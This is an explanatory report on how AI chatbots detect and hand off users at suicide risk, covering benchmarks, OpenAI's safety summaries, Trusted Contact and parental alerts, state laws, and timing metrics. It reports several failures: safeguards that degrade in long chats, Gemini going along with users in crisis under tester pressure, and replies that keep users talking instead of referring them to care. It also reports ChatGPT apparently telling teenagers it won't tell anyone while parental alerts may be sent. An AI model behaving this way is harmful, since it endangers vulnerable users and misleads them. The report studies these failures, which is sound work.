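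The agreement is reassuring because the two tests use different conversations, checklists and graders. To get the top rating, a reply must present crisis resources clearly and encourage the user to seek professional care and contact other people. It loses marks if it lists too many options or ignores whatever is stopping the user from seeking help. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the simulated users got no referral.

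Another limitation of VERA-MH is that the grader marks guidance to human care as not relevant if the assistant asks about suicide and the user denies suicidal thoughts. An assistant that accepts a false denial and moves on is therefore not penalised under that heading, even though people at risk often hide suicidal thoughts.

The test's designers also have a commercial interest in it, because they work for Spring Health, a mental-health company that offers its own AI. Spring Health reports that its product first scored 76 on VERA-MH, then 82 after changes based on the test results. Anyone can inspect the code and scoring rules, but a company that uses its own test to improve its product should expect to score well on it. The test also covers only the text of the chat, so the score doesn't reflect a crisis banner like the one in Ash or staff who step in from outside the chat.

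### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

An assistant can respond well to the first mention of suicide and badly to a later one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and gets a hotline number, but after many more messages gets an answer that breaks the company's rules.

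In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT recognises the danger at once but later fails to respond to it properly, so this isn't late detection in the usual sense. A company that recorded only the first detection would find no delay.

There is little outside evidence on this. On DistressBench, models scored 68.5% in multi-turn conversations and 74.2% in single-turn ones. However, three turns is still a short conversation, and the longer tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. Rein and colleagues also had clinicians rate the safety of every turn, but the ratings were too inconsistent to use.

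They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which human testers tried to provoke failures in Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eighteen contained at least one serious failure, most often going along with a user in crisis instead of intervening. These conversations show that one model can fail under persistent pressure, but not how often ordinary users encounter such failures.

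A model can also withdraw from the conversation when a user is in danger. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the open model OLMo-2-32b invited further dialogue less often as signs of risk accumulated. A reply that gives a phone number and ends the discussion may leave the user feeling dismissed and less willing to tell someone else.

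By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In a broader, automatically graded test on suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies complied with the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The company also estimated that non-compliant replies in real use had fallen by 65%.

OpenAI defined the standards, chose the conversations and did the grading, so these figures are best for comparing its own models. The clinicians who advised the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

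### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

Most tests and many detectors assess each conversation separately. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they don't expect to be alive at the end of the month, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks for help writing warm letters to five friends. The second request is harmless by itself, and an assistant that can't see Monday's chat has no reason to ask about it.

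OpenAI's remedy is the safety summary, which it describes in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note when a conversation contains signs of serious risk.
2. The system keeps the note for a limited time, separately from ChatGPT's general memory of the user.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account and can respond more cautiously, for example by calming the situation or refusing dangerous details.

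In the example, a note about Monday's message could lead ChatGPT to ask on Thursday what the letters are for. In terms of the CUSUM rule described earlier, the evidence score no longer restarts at zero with each chat.

OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others. Within single long conversations, they improved by 50% and 16% respectively. These single-conversation gains probably came from new training rather than the summaries, since the model could already see the earlier messages.

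The company doesn't give the rates it started from. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses grew by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, because it can't exceed 100% afterwards. By the same reasoning, the starting rate across several conversations was at most 72%. These were deliberately hard cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but they suggest that the 95% reliability of October 2025 didn't extend to conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually.

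Reviewers rated the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to respond cautiously to someone who was never at risk. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

### Two deaths

Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide after apparently turning to ChatGPT for advice. In September 2025 his father, Matthew Raine, told a US Senate hearing that the family believed the death was avoidable (Harvard Gazette, *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling*, 2025).

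The family's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's systems flagged messages from Adam and that nobody intervened. If the allegation is true, the failure came after detection.

OpenAI's general policy in 2025 provided few ways for a person to intervene. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI described human review for users who planned to harm others, but said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It was still exploring ways to reach a contact chosen by the user, a feature it later introduced as Trusted Contact.

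Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found her conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry on her laptop. Her mother, Laura Reiley, gave the nearly 1,800-page log to NPR. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted the line. Reiley says her daughter's human therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

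Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The log can't show whether she is right, because nobody knows whom her daughter would have told otherwise. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs and connect people with local crisis resources, but that describes the product in general, not this case. The family chose not to sue.

Two cases can't show how often assistants fail people in danger. A user who gets help and recovers rarely makes the news.

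### Is the delay in recognition or in action?

DistressBench's counts allow a rough comparison. It has 713 conversations with criteria for both recognition and resources. Testing 25 models three times on each gives 53,475 graded conversations.

| Result | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one recognition criterion | 17,138 | 32% |
| Met all recognition criteria but missed at least one resource criterion | 12,824 | 24% |
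| Met all criteria of both kinds | 23,513 | 44% |

Incomplete recognition was therefore more common than incomplete action after full recognition. This seems to contradict the usual summary of the benchmark. However, the first row probably overstates how often the models missed a crisis, because a reply that refers the user to 988 without naming the danger can fail a recognition criterion. The clinicians who checked the grading also disagreed more about recognition than about anything else.

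Assistants respond much better to a crisis when the user speaks about it plainly. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a comparison by Slingshot, which makes Ash, in which three versions of ChatGPT all recognised direct questions about suicide and gave crisis resources. With subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time, compared with 6% for Ash. Slingshot has an interest in showing that Ash is safer than ChatGPT, but less of an interest in showing that ChatGPT did well on the direct questions.

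Four of the six models that Peart and colleagues tested also did far worse when the same cues appeared across 21 turns instead of in one message. In *K-Bench* (2026), another test with simulated patients, the leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones repeatedly failed to explore risk.

Leading assistants usually recognise a danger that the user states openly. Once they have, most of the remaining delay comes from incomplete guidance and the lack of anyone to take over. Slow recognition is still a serious cause of delay when the user only hints or the signs build up over many messages. None of these benchmarks measured how many turns pass between the first sign and the first referral, so the size of each delay is unknown.

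## Who takes over when the assistant has no staff behind it?

When ChatGPT or Claude detects that a user may be suicidal, no counsellor is available to join the chat. The company can direct the user to outside help, contact someone on the user's behalf, or change how the assistant replies in the meantime.

| Response to the alarm | Who has to act next | When a person first gets in touch |
|---|---|---|
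| Show a crisis line | The user | When the line answers |
| Switch to a more careful model | Nobody | Not as a result of the switch |
| Alert a parent | Company reviewers, then the parent | When the parent sees the alert and responds |
| Alert a contact the user has chosen | Company reviewers, then the contact | When the contact sees the alert and responds |
| Involve emergency services | Company staff, then responders | When responders call or arrive |

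The first two can happen within seconds, but neither brings in a person unless the user acts. The other three don't depend on the user making a call, but each adds its own delays.

### A crisis line on the screen

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner when it finds possible suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the banner too. The user can then chat with a trained professional, phone a helpline or look up services in their own country. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also lists a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through moments of suicidal thinking.

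Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered a way to call or text 988 directly from the platform, and it held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject.

A button like this saves the user from copying down a number, but it is still a referral. If someone hesitates for two hours before pressing it, the response delay is at least two hours, and they then have to explain everything again to a counsellor who hasn't seen the chat.

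A false alarm does little harm when it only shows the user a banner, so the company can show one at the first weak sign of distress. It couldn't do that if every alarm sent a message to the user's mother.

The assistant's reply may work against the banner. In tests for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), chatbots tended to end their messages with follow-up questions that encouraged users to keep talking "rather than handoff to human care". The assistant could instead ask whether the user can call now and what would make that easier. If it asked no questions at all, the user might feel dismissed.

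### Switching to a more careful model

ChatGPT runs on several models, and a router chooses between quick ones and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

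A better reply may matter a great deal while the user decides whether to call someone. But the switch happens only if the router detects the distress, so it can't speed up detection. It may not fix missing referrals either. On DistressBench, models could usually identify the reply that included the missing item but still preferred the one without it. A model with the same preference could leave out the crisis line again, however long it reasons.

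### Trusted Contact, step by step

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults a way to name someone whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

1. The user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address and, preferably, a phone number.
2. The contact receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
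3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

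The May announcement refers to self-harm throughout, while the help page mentions only suicide, so the trigger may now be narrower.

The feature can help in a crisis only if the first two steps happen beforehand. The flag in step 3 ends the detection delay, but the response delay continues through the last three steps and beyond, because the alert reaches the contact, not the user. An invented example shows where delays can occur.

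| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:10 p.m. | The user first hints at suicidal thoughts |
| 11:40 p.m. | The monitoring system flags the conversation, and ChatGPT tells the user |
| 12:30 a.m. | Reviewers approve an alert |
| 12:31 a.m. | A text arrives while the contact is asleep |
| 7:15 a.m. | The contact reads it |
| 7:25 a.m. | The contact reaches the user by phone |

The detection delay is 30 minutes and the response delay is 7 hours 45 minutes. The review took 50 minutes, which is within OpenAI's target and about 11% of the response delay. Halving the review time would not have shortened the delay, because the contact would still have read the text at 7:15. In the afternoon, when the contact might look at their phone within a minute, the review would make up most of the response delay.

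Each account can have only one contact. If a contact has a 50% chance of seeing an alert within ten minutes, a second one would raise the chance that somebody sees it to 75%, provided the two are independent. Two people asleep in the same house are not independent, so a friend in another time zone would be a better second contact.

Trusted Contact falls between a referral and a handoff. Someone else can reach out, which matters if the user can't bring themselves to call anyone. But the reviewers who assess the danger don't talk to the user, and the contact who can talk to the user gets almost none of the context, as in a cold transfer. The contact doesn't take over responsibility either: OpenAI's sample alert tells the contact they are "not responsible for keeping them safe", and the help page warns that the feature is not an emergency service. That is fair to an untrained friend, but the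 user is still without a professional unless someone calls one.

### How many people have a contact?

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) found that users could easily miss the feature. The reporter had never received a notice about it, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened her first account heard nothing about it during setup. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested she was thinking of another app, then confirmed that the feature existed after she corrected it.

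This was only a handful of people, but it fits with how the feature works. Users have to find it in the settings, and it doesn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI told NPR it was working on that. OpenAI also said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone is typing about suicidal thoughts. That could be too late to help that night, because the contact first has to see the invitation and accept it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

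OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption", and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement" with the parental controls described below. OpenAI did not say in either statement how many people had enrolled, how many alerts had gone out, or how many of those alerts were false.

A rough calculation shows how many reviewers large-scale use would require. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. Suppose 5% of them, or 50 million people, had an active contact. The detector in the earlier example found 90% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 567,000 of these 50 million users a week, or nearly 3,400 an hour. If each review took five minutes, this would keep an average of about 280 reviewers busy around the clock. If the detector flagged only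 the 75,000 people with explicit signs, it would keep about 37 reviewers busy.

OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. Unless reviews are much quicker than this, either far fewer people have enrolled or the threshold for a flag is much stricter. A strict threshold makes the one-hour target easier to meet, but it also delays flags and misses more cases. The target covers only the time after a flag, so OpenAI could always meet it and still help people too late.

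### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced a similar system for teenagers in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and trained reviewers assess flagged conversations before the parent gets an alert. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the system will sometimes raise a false alarm and argues that this is better than staying silent. Since August 2026, the alerts have also covered disordered eating.

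OpenAI's target for alerting parents has become stricter. At launch, the company would try to contact them within a few hours, according to the security company Bitdefender. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the commitment was less than one hour.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested whether the alerts arrive. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent account and played four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

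The testers did get four alerts in a separate part of the assessment, where they sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks.

| Testing period in 2026 | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | When the alerts came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to mid-August | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Late August to September | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on those topics |

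The ratio of two alerts to 251 serious prompts overstates the problem, because all 450 prompts in the second period went through a single account and no parent needs 251 messages about the same child. More worryingly, neither alert was followed by another as the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued. In the first period, one of the two alerts came three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, a serious delay regardless of the number of prompts.

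The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert. OpenAI gave the Institute another explanation, saying that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, partly because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult.

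The linking delay can't explain every missing alert, because some of the accounts that produced none had been linked for more than three hours. The Institute doesn't report how many. The accounts that did produce alerts were also paid and had been in use for weeks, while the others were free and new. Repeating the same conversations on new accounts that have been linked for a day would help to separate these explanations.

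The same assessment found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists considered warranted. OpenAI replied that its larger dataset shows an increase in hotline displays to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both could be true, since a product can show hotlines more often overall and still leave them out when someone needs one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the Institute receives money from some of the companies it evaluates but keeps editorial control.

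Alerts in under an hour are technically possible. When the Institute tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is also more likely than an email to wake someone. However, these apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes calls easier to staff.

Oregon's justice department sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion in November 2026, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to parents about safety, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

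### Emergency services

If a parent doesn't respond, the remaining option is to send police or other emergency services. When it launched parental alerts, OpenAI was still working out when to contact them, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, tells parents to call emergency services themselves if a teenager may be in immediate danger.

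A consumer assistant is in a worse position than a crisis line to make that decision. A 988 counsellor can first ask questions, try less invasive options and stay on the line until help arrives. OpenAI's reviewers assess a conversation that may be up to an hour old by the time they finish. By then, the user may have called a friend or moved somewhere else. Because an unwanted police visit can do harm, alerting a relative first is reasonable in most cases, but nobody will act if the relative is asleep when the danger is immediate.

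### Privacy, unsafe relatives and silence

Both alert systems require strangers at OpenAI to assess some of the most private things a person has written. The company limits what it shares beyond those reviewers by leaving the transcript out of the alert. It also tells adults with a trusted contact when it flags their conversation, and doesn't send the conversation for review under the trusted contact feature without this notice.

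Leaving out the transcript makes it harder for the recipient to help. A parent can't tell whether the child mentioned an old injury or a plan for tonight. The alerts the Institute received didn't include the time of the conversation either. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing private and would help a parent decide whether to drive home now or talk at dinner.

Alerting a relative can endanger the user, since even a short alert without quotations could set off a violent parent. One of the Institute's invented teenagers was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father, and one of the test messages warned that the writer's father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who read that might reasonably decide against an alert, but the test counted a missing alert as a failure. This danger can't explain why the other three teenagers' parents received nothing.

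OpenAI protects teenagers mainly by requiring their consent. A teenager has to accept the link and can end it at any time, but ending it sends the parent a notice, which could cause trouble at home. Refusing the link avoids that danger but leaves the teenager without alerts to anyone, since each account can link to only one parent or guardian. Adults are safer because they choose their contact and can change who it is. Letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give them some of the same protection, though the company would have to make sure the adult was safe.

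The last objection is that alerts may discourage people from talking. Someone who knows that a message could reach their sister may choose milder words or move to another app. Callers to 988 who fear a police visit are also tempted to hold back. A company can't avoid this by hiding the alerts, because users will feel deceived when one goes out. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney, quoted by Tech Times UK, said ChatGPT assures teenagers that it won't tell anybody about these conversations. That may not be true if their accounts are linked.

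Some evidence suggests that people want a trusted contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that her team had held focus groups with people from its peer support groups, many of whom had survived attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts. The participants liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while thinking clearly, but they had already told others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone will respond as readily, because many see themselves as a burden. The feature may therefore appeal most to people who already have someone to call.

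None of this shows how often users hold back because of alerts. The notice in step 4 probably makes some people withdraw and leads others to call their contact themselves, which would be the best outcome and might not need an alert. OpenAI could count how often each happens, at least among users who agree to a follow-up question.

### What the law requires

California and New York have laws on how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users. These laws apply to systems that can sustain something like a personal relationship, and California's excludes bots used only for customer service. Whether they cover a general-purpose assistant may depend on how it behaves and how people use it.

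California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

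New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, when they are detected, a referral to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither New York's law nor California's requires a handoff, an alert to a relative or a human review, and neither sets a time limit for detecting the danger or making the referral. The only intervals they set are for reminding users that they are not talking to a person. New York requires AI companions to do this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and California requires similar reminders for users the operator knows are minors.

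California's reports won't show delays either. An operator that shows a crisis line at the first hint of danger and one that waits an hour would each record one referral. A rising total could mean better detection, more users in danger or more false alarms. The reports would be far more useful if they included the number of messages between the first sign of danger and the referral, although someone would have to read a sample of conversations to find that first sign.

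Under AB 1609, California's customer-service law, a customer with a missing refund can ask for a person, and a large company must try to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment. A suicidal user of a companion app is entitled only to a referral. A practical reason for the difference is that many retailers already employ people who can issue refunds, while most app makers employ no counsellors. A deadline for the referral would require no new staff, because software can display a crisis line as soon as it detects the danger.

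## How can the timing of a handoff be tested?

A deadline for a handoff or referral is useful only if evaluators can measure how late the assistant acted. They can't do that with scores based on whole conversations.

Suppose 20 out of 100 service chats fail in the same way as the refund chat in the first section. A repetition rule and a sentiment monitor each flag 16 of the failing chats and the same 4 healthy ones. Both classify 92 of the 100 chats correctly, and both have an F1 of 0.80, since 80% of their alarms are correct and they catch 80% of the failures. But the repetition rule goes off in turn 5, two turns after the assistant's error, and the sentiment monitor goes off in turn 7, when the customer is already furious.

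This also happens with real data. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for turning a running estimate of failure into an alert. On BETOLD, the collection of phone calls with automated agents, a simple threshold and a rule trained by reinforcement learning both reached a maximum accuracy of 79.7%. On a score that also rewards early alerts, the simple threshold got 0.511 and the trained rule got 0.361.

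### Scoring the two alarms

The table shows several timing measures for the two detectors. The F1 measures use all 100 chats, and the others use only the refund chat.

| Measure | Alarm in turn 5 | Alarm in turn 7 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | higher |
| Golden Transfer within Tolerance, only turn 3 labelled | 0.80 | 0.41 | higher |
| Golden Transfer within Tolerance, turns 3 to 7 labelled | 1.00 | 1.00 | higher |
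| ERDE, deadline of 5 turns | 0.50 | 0.88 | lower |
| ERDE, deadline of 50 turns | 0.00 | 0.00 | lower |
| Latency-weighted F1, standard setting | 0.79 | 0.78 | higher |
| Latency-weighted F1, adjusted to ten-turn chats | 0.61 | 0.52 | higher |
| Detection delay | 2 turns | 4 turns | lower |

**Golden Transfer within Tolerance**, which Liu and colleagues designed for their Taobao chats, gives partial credit to an alarm close to the right message. An alarm Δ turns from the nearest turn labelled as needing a handoff scores e<sup>−Δ²/(2T²)</sup>, where T is the tolerance. With T = 3 and only turn 3 labelled, the alarm in turn 5 scores e<sup>−4/18</sup> = 0.80 and the alarm in turn 7 scores e<sup>−16/18</sup> = 0.41. Another setting, λ, can penalize late alarms more than early ones. With λ = 0.5, the two scores fall to 0.64 and 0.17.

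When a chat has several labelled turns, the measure can give an early alarm and a late one the same score. Under Liu and colleagues' instructions, both an unsatisfactory answer and an angry message call for a handoff, so an annotator could label every turn from 3 to 7. Both alarms then score 1, because each falls on a labelled turn. This will happen often, since chats that needed a handoff had about two labelled messages on average in their data. Comparing only the first alarm with the first labelled turn would fix the problem.

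The measure also gives credit for alarms raised before anything has gone wrong. A handoff in turn 1, when the customer has only said hello, scores the same 0.80 as one in turn 5. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) applies a stricter rule to grooming chats, counting an alarm as correct only if it comes at a turn labelled as risky. A handoff test could also set separate tolerances for early and late alarms, like the measure for sensor-style data described in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025).

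The **early risk detection error (ERDE)** comes from research on depression in social media posts. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) lists the penalties one competition used: 1 for a missed case, about 0.13 for a false alarm, and 0 for correctly staying silent. The penalty for a correct alarm after k messages was 1 − 1/(1 + e<sup>k−o</sup>), where o is a deadline. With a deadline of five turns, the penalty is 0.50 for the alarm in turn 5 and 0.88 for the alarm in turn 7.

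The deadline is measured from the start of the conversation, not from when the problem begins. If the assistant had made the same error in turn 13, an alarm in turn 15 would receive a penalty of almost exactly 1, as much as a missed case, even though the delay was still two turns.

Light penalties for false alarms cause another problem. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a yearly competition on detecting mental-health risks online. The depression task had 102 depressed users and 807 others. With a deadline of 5, an entry that flagged practically everybody and one that flagged almost nobody both had an ERDE of 0.11. An entry with an F1 of 0.75 had an ERDE of 0.10, hardly any better.

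A variant of ERDE replaces the number of messages with the percentage of the user's messages read so far. Parapar and colleagues object that a live system can't know how many messages are still to come. In a service chat, the alarm also changes the total number of messages. For example, the refund chat ended in turn 10 because a person took over in turn 8. The earliness score that Baidya and colleagues use has the same weakness, since it measures the time of an alert as a share of the conversation's length.

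Sadeque and colleagues proposed **latency-weighted F1** in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* to address ERDE's faults. Each correct alarm after k messages gets a penalty of −1 + 2/(1 + e<sup>−p(k−1)</sup>), which is zero after the first message and approaches 1 for very late alarms. The final score is F1 × (1 − the median penalty).

The setting p determines how fast the penalty grows. Sadeque and colleagues chose it so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user. The competition's value of 0.0078 puts that point at about 142 posts, so a difference of two turns barely changes the penalty, and a company that copied this value would conclude that the two detectors were equally fast. For ten-turn chats, the same principle gives p = ln(3)/9 = 0.122, which makes the gap between the detectors visible.

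The median also doesn't show how late the slowest alarms are. If 9 of the repetition rule's 16 correct alarms came in turn 5 and the other 7 in turn 10, the rule's score would still be 0.61.

**Delay against false alarms.** A test can instead report delay and false alarms separately, without combining them into one score. *Shorter Latency of Real-time Epileptic Seizure Detection via Probabilistic Prediction* (2023) reports the seconds from seizure onset to alarm and the number of false detections per hour. Varying the threshold gives a curve of delay against false alarms, like the trade-off in the CUSUM example. The delays in the next table come from the refund chat, and the false-alarm rates are invented.

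| Rule | Delay | False alarms per 1,000 healthy chats |
|---|---|---|
| Second request for the same thing | 1 turn | 150 |
| Third request | 2 turns | 40 |
| Fourth request | 3 turns | 10 |
| Angry message | 4 turns | 40 |

Waiting for the third request causes as many false alarms as waiting for an angry message, but takes half as long. A manager can therefore rule out waiting for an angry message and choose between the remaining rules according to how many false alarms the staff can handle.

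Average delay can mislead because it leaves out missed cases. Suppose a detector catches three failing chats 1, 2 and 9 turns after onset, an average of 4. A stricter version catches the first two after 2 and 3 turns and misses the third. Its average is 2.5 turns, although it did worse on every chat. A safer measure is the share of all failing chats caught within, say, two turns of onset, which is two out of three for the first version and one out of three for the stricter one.

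That share is the most useful single measure for a handoff because it is easy to interpret and counts missed cases as failures. But calculating it requires knowing when the distress began.

### When was the right moment?

Experts can disagree badly when they rate a conversation turn by turn. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate 492 assistant replies from DistressBench conversations for safety and fitness to send. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they checked final replies against a list of criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis, so their benchmark can't show whether replies got worse as conversations went on.

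This is only indirect evidence about onset, because the clinicians rated the assistant's replies and not the user's state. Kappa can also be low when raters agree most of the time. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each call a random 5% of replies unsafe, they will agree on 90.5% of replies by chance, and kappa will be zero. On the final replies, the clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, but kappa was 0.27.

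The paper doesn't report raw agreement for the turn-by-turn ratings, so this effect may explain part of the low figure. Even so, the labels would still be unsuitable for measuring lateness, because finding the onset depends on the few turns that raters mark as different from the rest, and agreement on the ordinary turns doesn't help.

Other studies report much better agreement. Liu and colleagues report kappas of 0.92 and 0.89 on which messages call for a handoff. One expert labelled each chat and another checked at least half of them, so the second opinion may not have been independent. In the study by Areias and colleagues, the psychologists who labelled risk usually chose the same turn.

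The wording of the question probably matters a lot. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed most on whether a reply contained something identifiable, such as a crisis line, and least on whether it showed recognition, compassion or de-escalation. Rein and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to their guidelines, which didn't specify whether a reply had to name the user's distress or could just act on it. For the refund chat, annotators would probably agree more often on "In which turn did the assistant first fail to explain the missing belt refund?" than on "When did this chat start to go wrong?"

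A company can also define the right moment for a handoff by a rule, such as the three-requests policy that Mazza and Levi test on 371 support dialogues. A message that adds a new question, constraint or piece of information doesn't count as a repeat. By this rule, the right moment in the refund chat is turn 5, and nobody has to judge the customer's mood. But the test only measures whether an assistant follows the rule, not whether three requests are too many.

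Sometimes risk has no clear onset. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a competition in which even the users labelled as negative were already at some risk. The task was therefore to recognise when someone crossed a critical level, not when risk first appeared. The paper suggests setting each user's ERDE deadline according to their behaviour.

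### Hindsight and live decisions

The best direct evidence on how people judge timing comes from group chats. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations about research topics or shared plans. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. For each message, members of the group marked the best turn to add it and the range of acceptable turns.

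Everyone chose the same best turn for only 30% of the messages, but the acceptable ranges overlapped for 77%. Handoff labels should therefore mark a range too. If annotators decide that a handoff in the refund chat was reasonable between turns 3 and 5, the repetition rule was on time and the sentiment monitor was two turns late.

The researchers then tested 15 language models in 28 configurations.

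| Who decided, and what they could see | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People from outside the group, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |

Models that seemed to have good timing in hindsight did much worse live. People also found the live task hard. Letting the models see five turns ahead before each decision raised their first score only to 22.4%.

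The live models were more often too early than too late, placing 46.4% of the messages before anyone's acceptable range began and only 1.0% after every range had ended. The test's design may be part of the reason, because a model has to answer yes or no after every turn and its first yes is final. If the range starts after 25 turns, a 2.5% chance of a mistaken yes at each turn would make 47% of placements premature. The models also gave the message's relevance as their reason for speaking in 92.8% of cases, and considered waiting for a later moment in only 0.14%.

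These results show that a test should reveal the conversation one turn at a time, because a score based on the complete transcript can make a detector's timing look far better than it will be in use. They don't predict whether a handoff detector will be early or late, since adding a fact to a group chat is different from calling in a member of staff.

Human labels have the same problem, because someone who knows that the customer gets angry in turn 7 will read turn 4 differently. Baidya and colleagues had three language models read complete customer-support conversations that had failed and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. On average, the first highly relevant turn came 73% of the way through. Human annotators checked 50 conversations from the study's five datasets and found a similar late pattern. But all the raters could see how each conversation had unfolded, so the figure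 doesn't show when an attentive person would have noticed the trouble.

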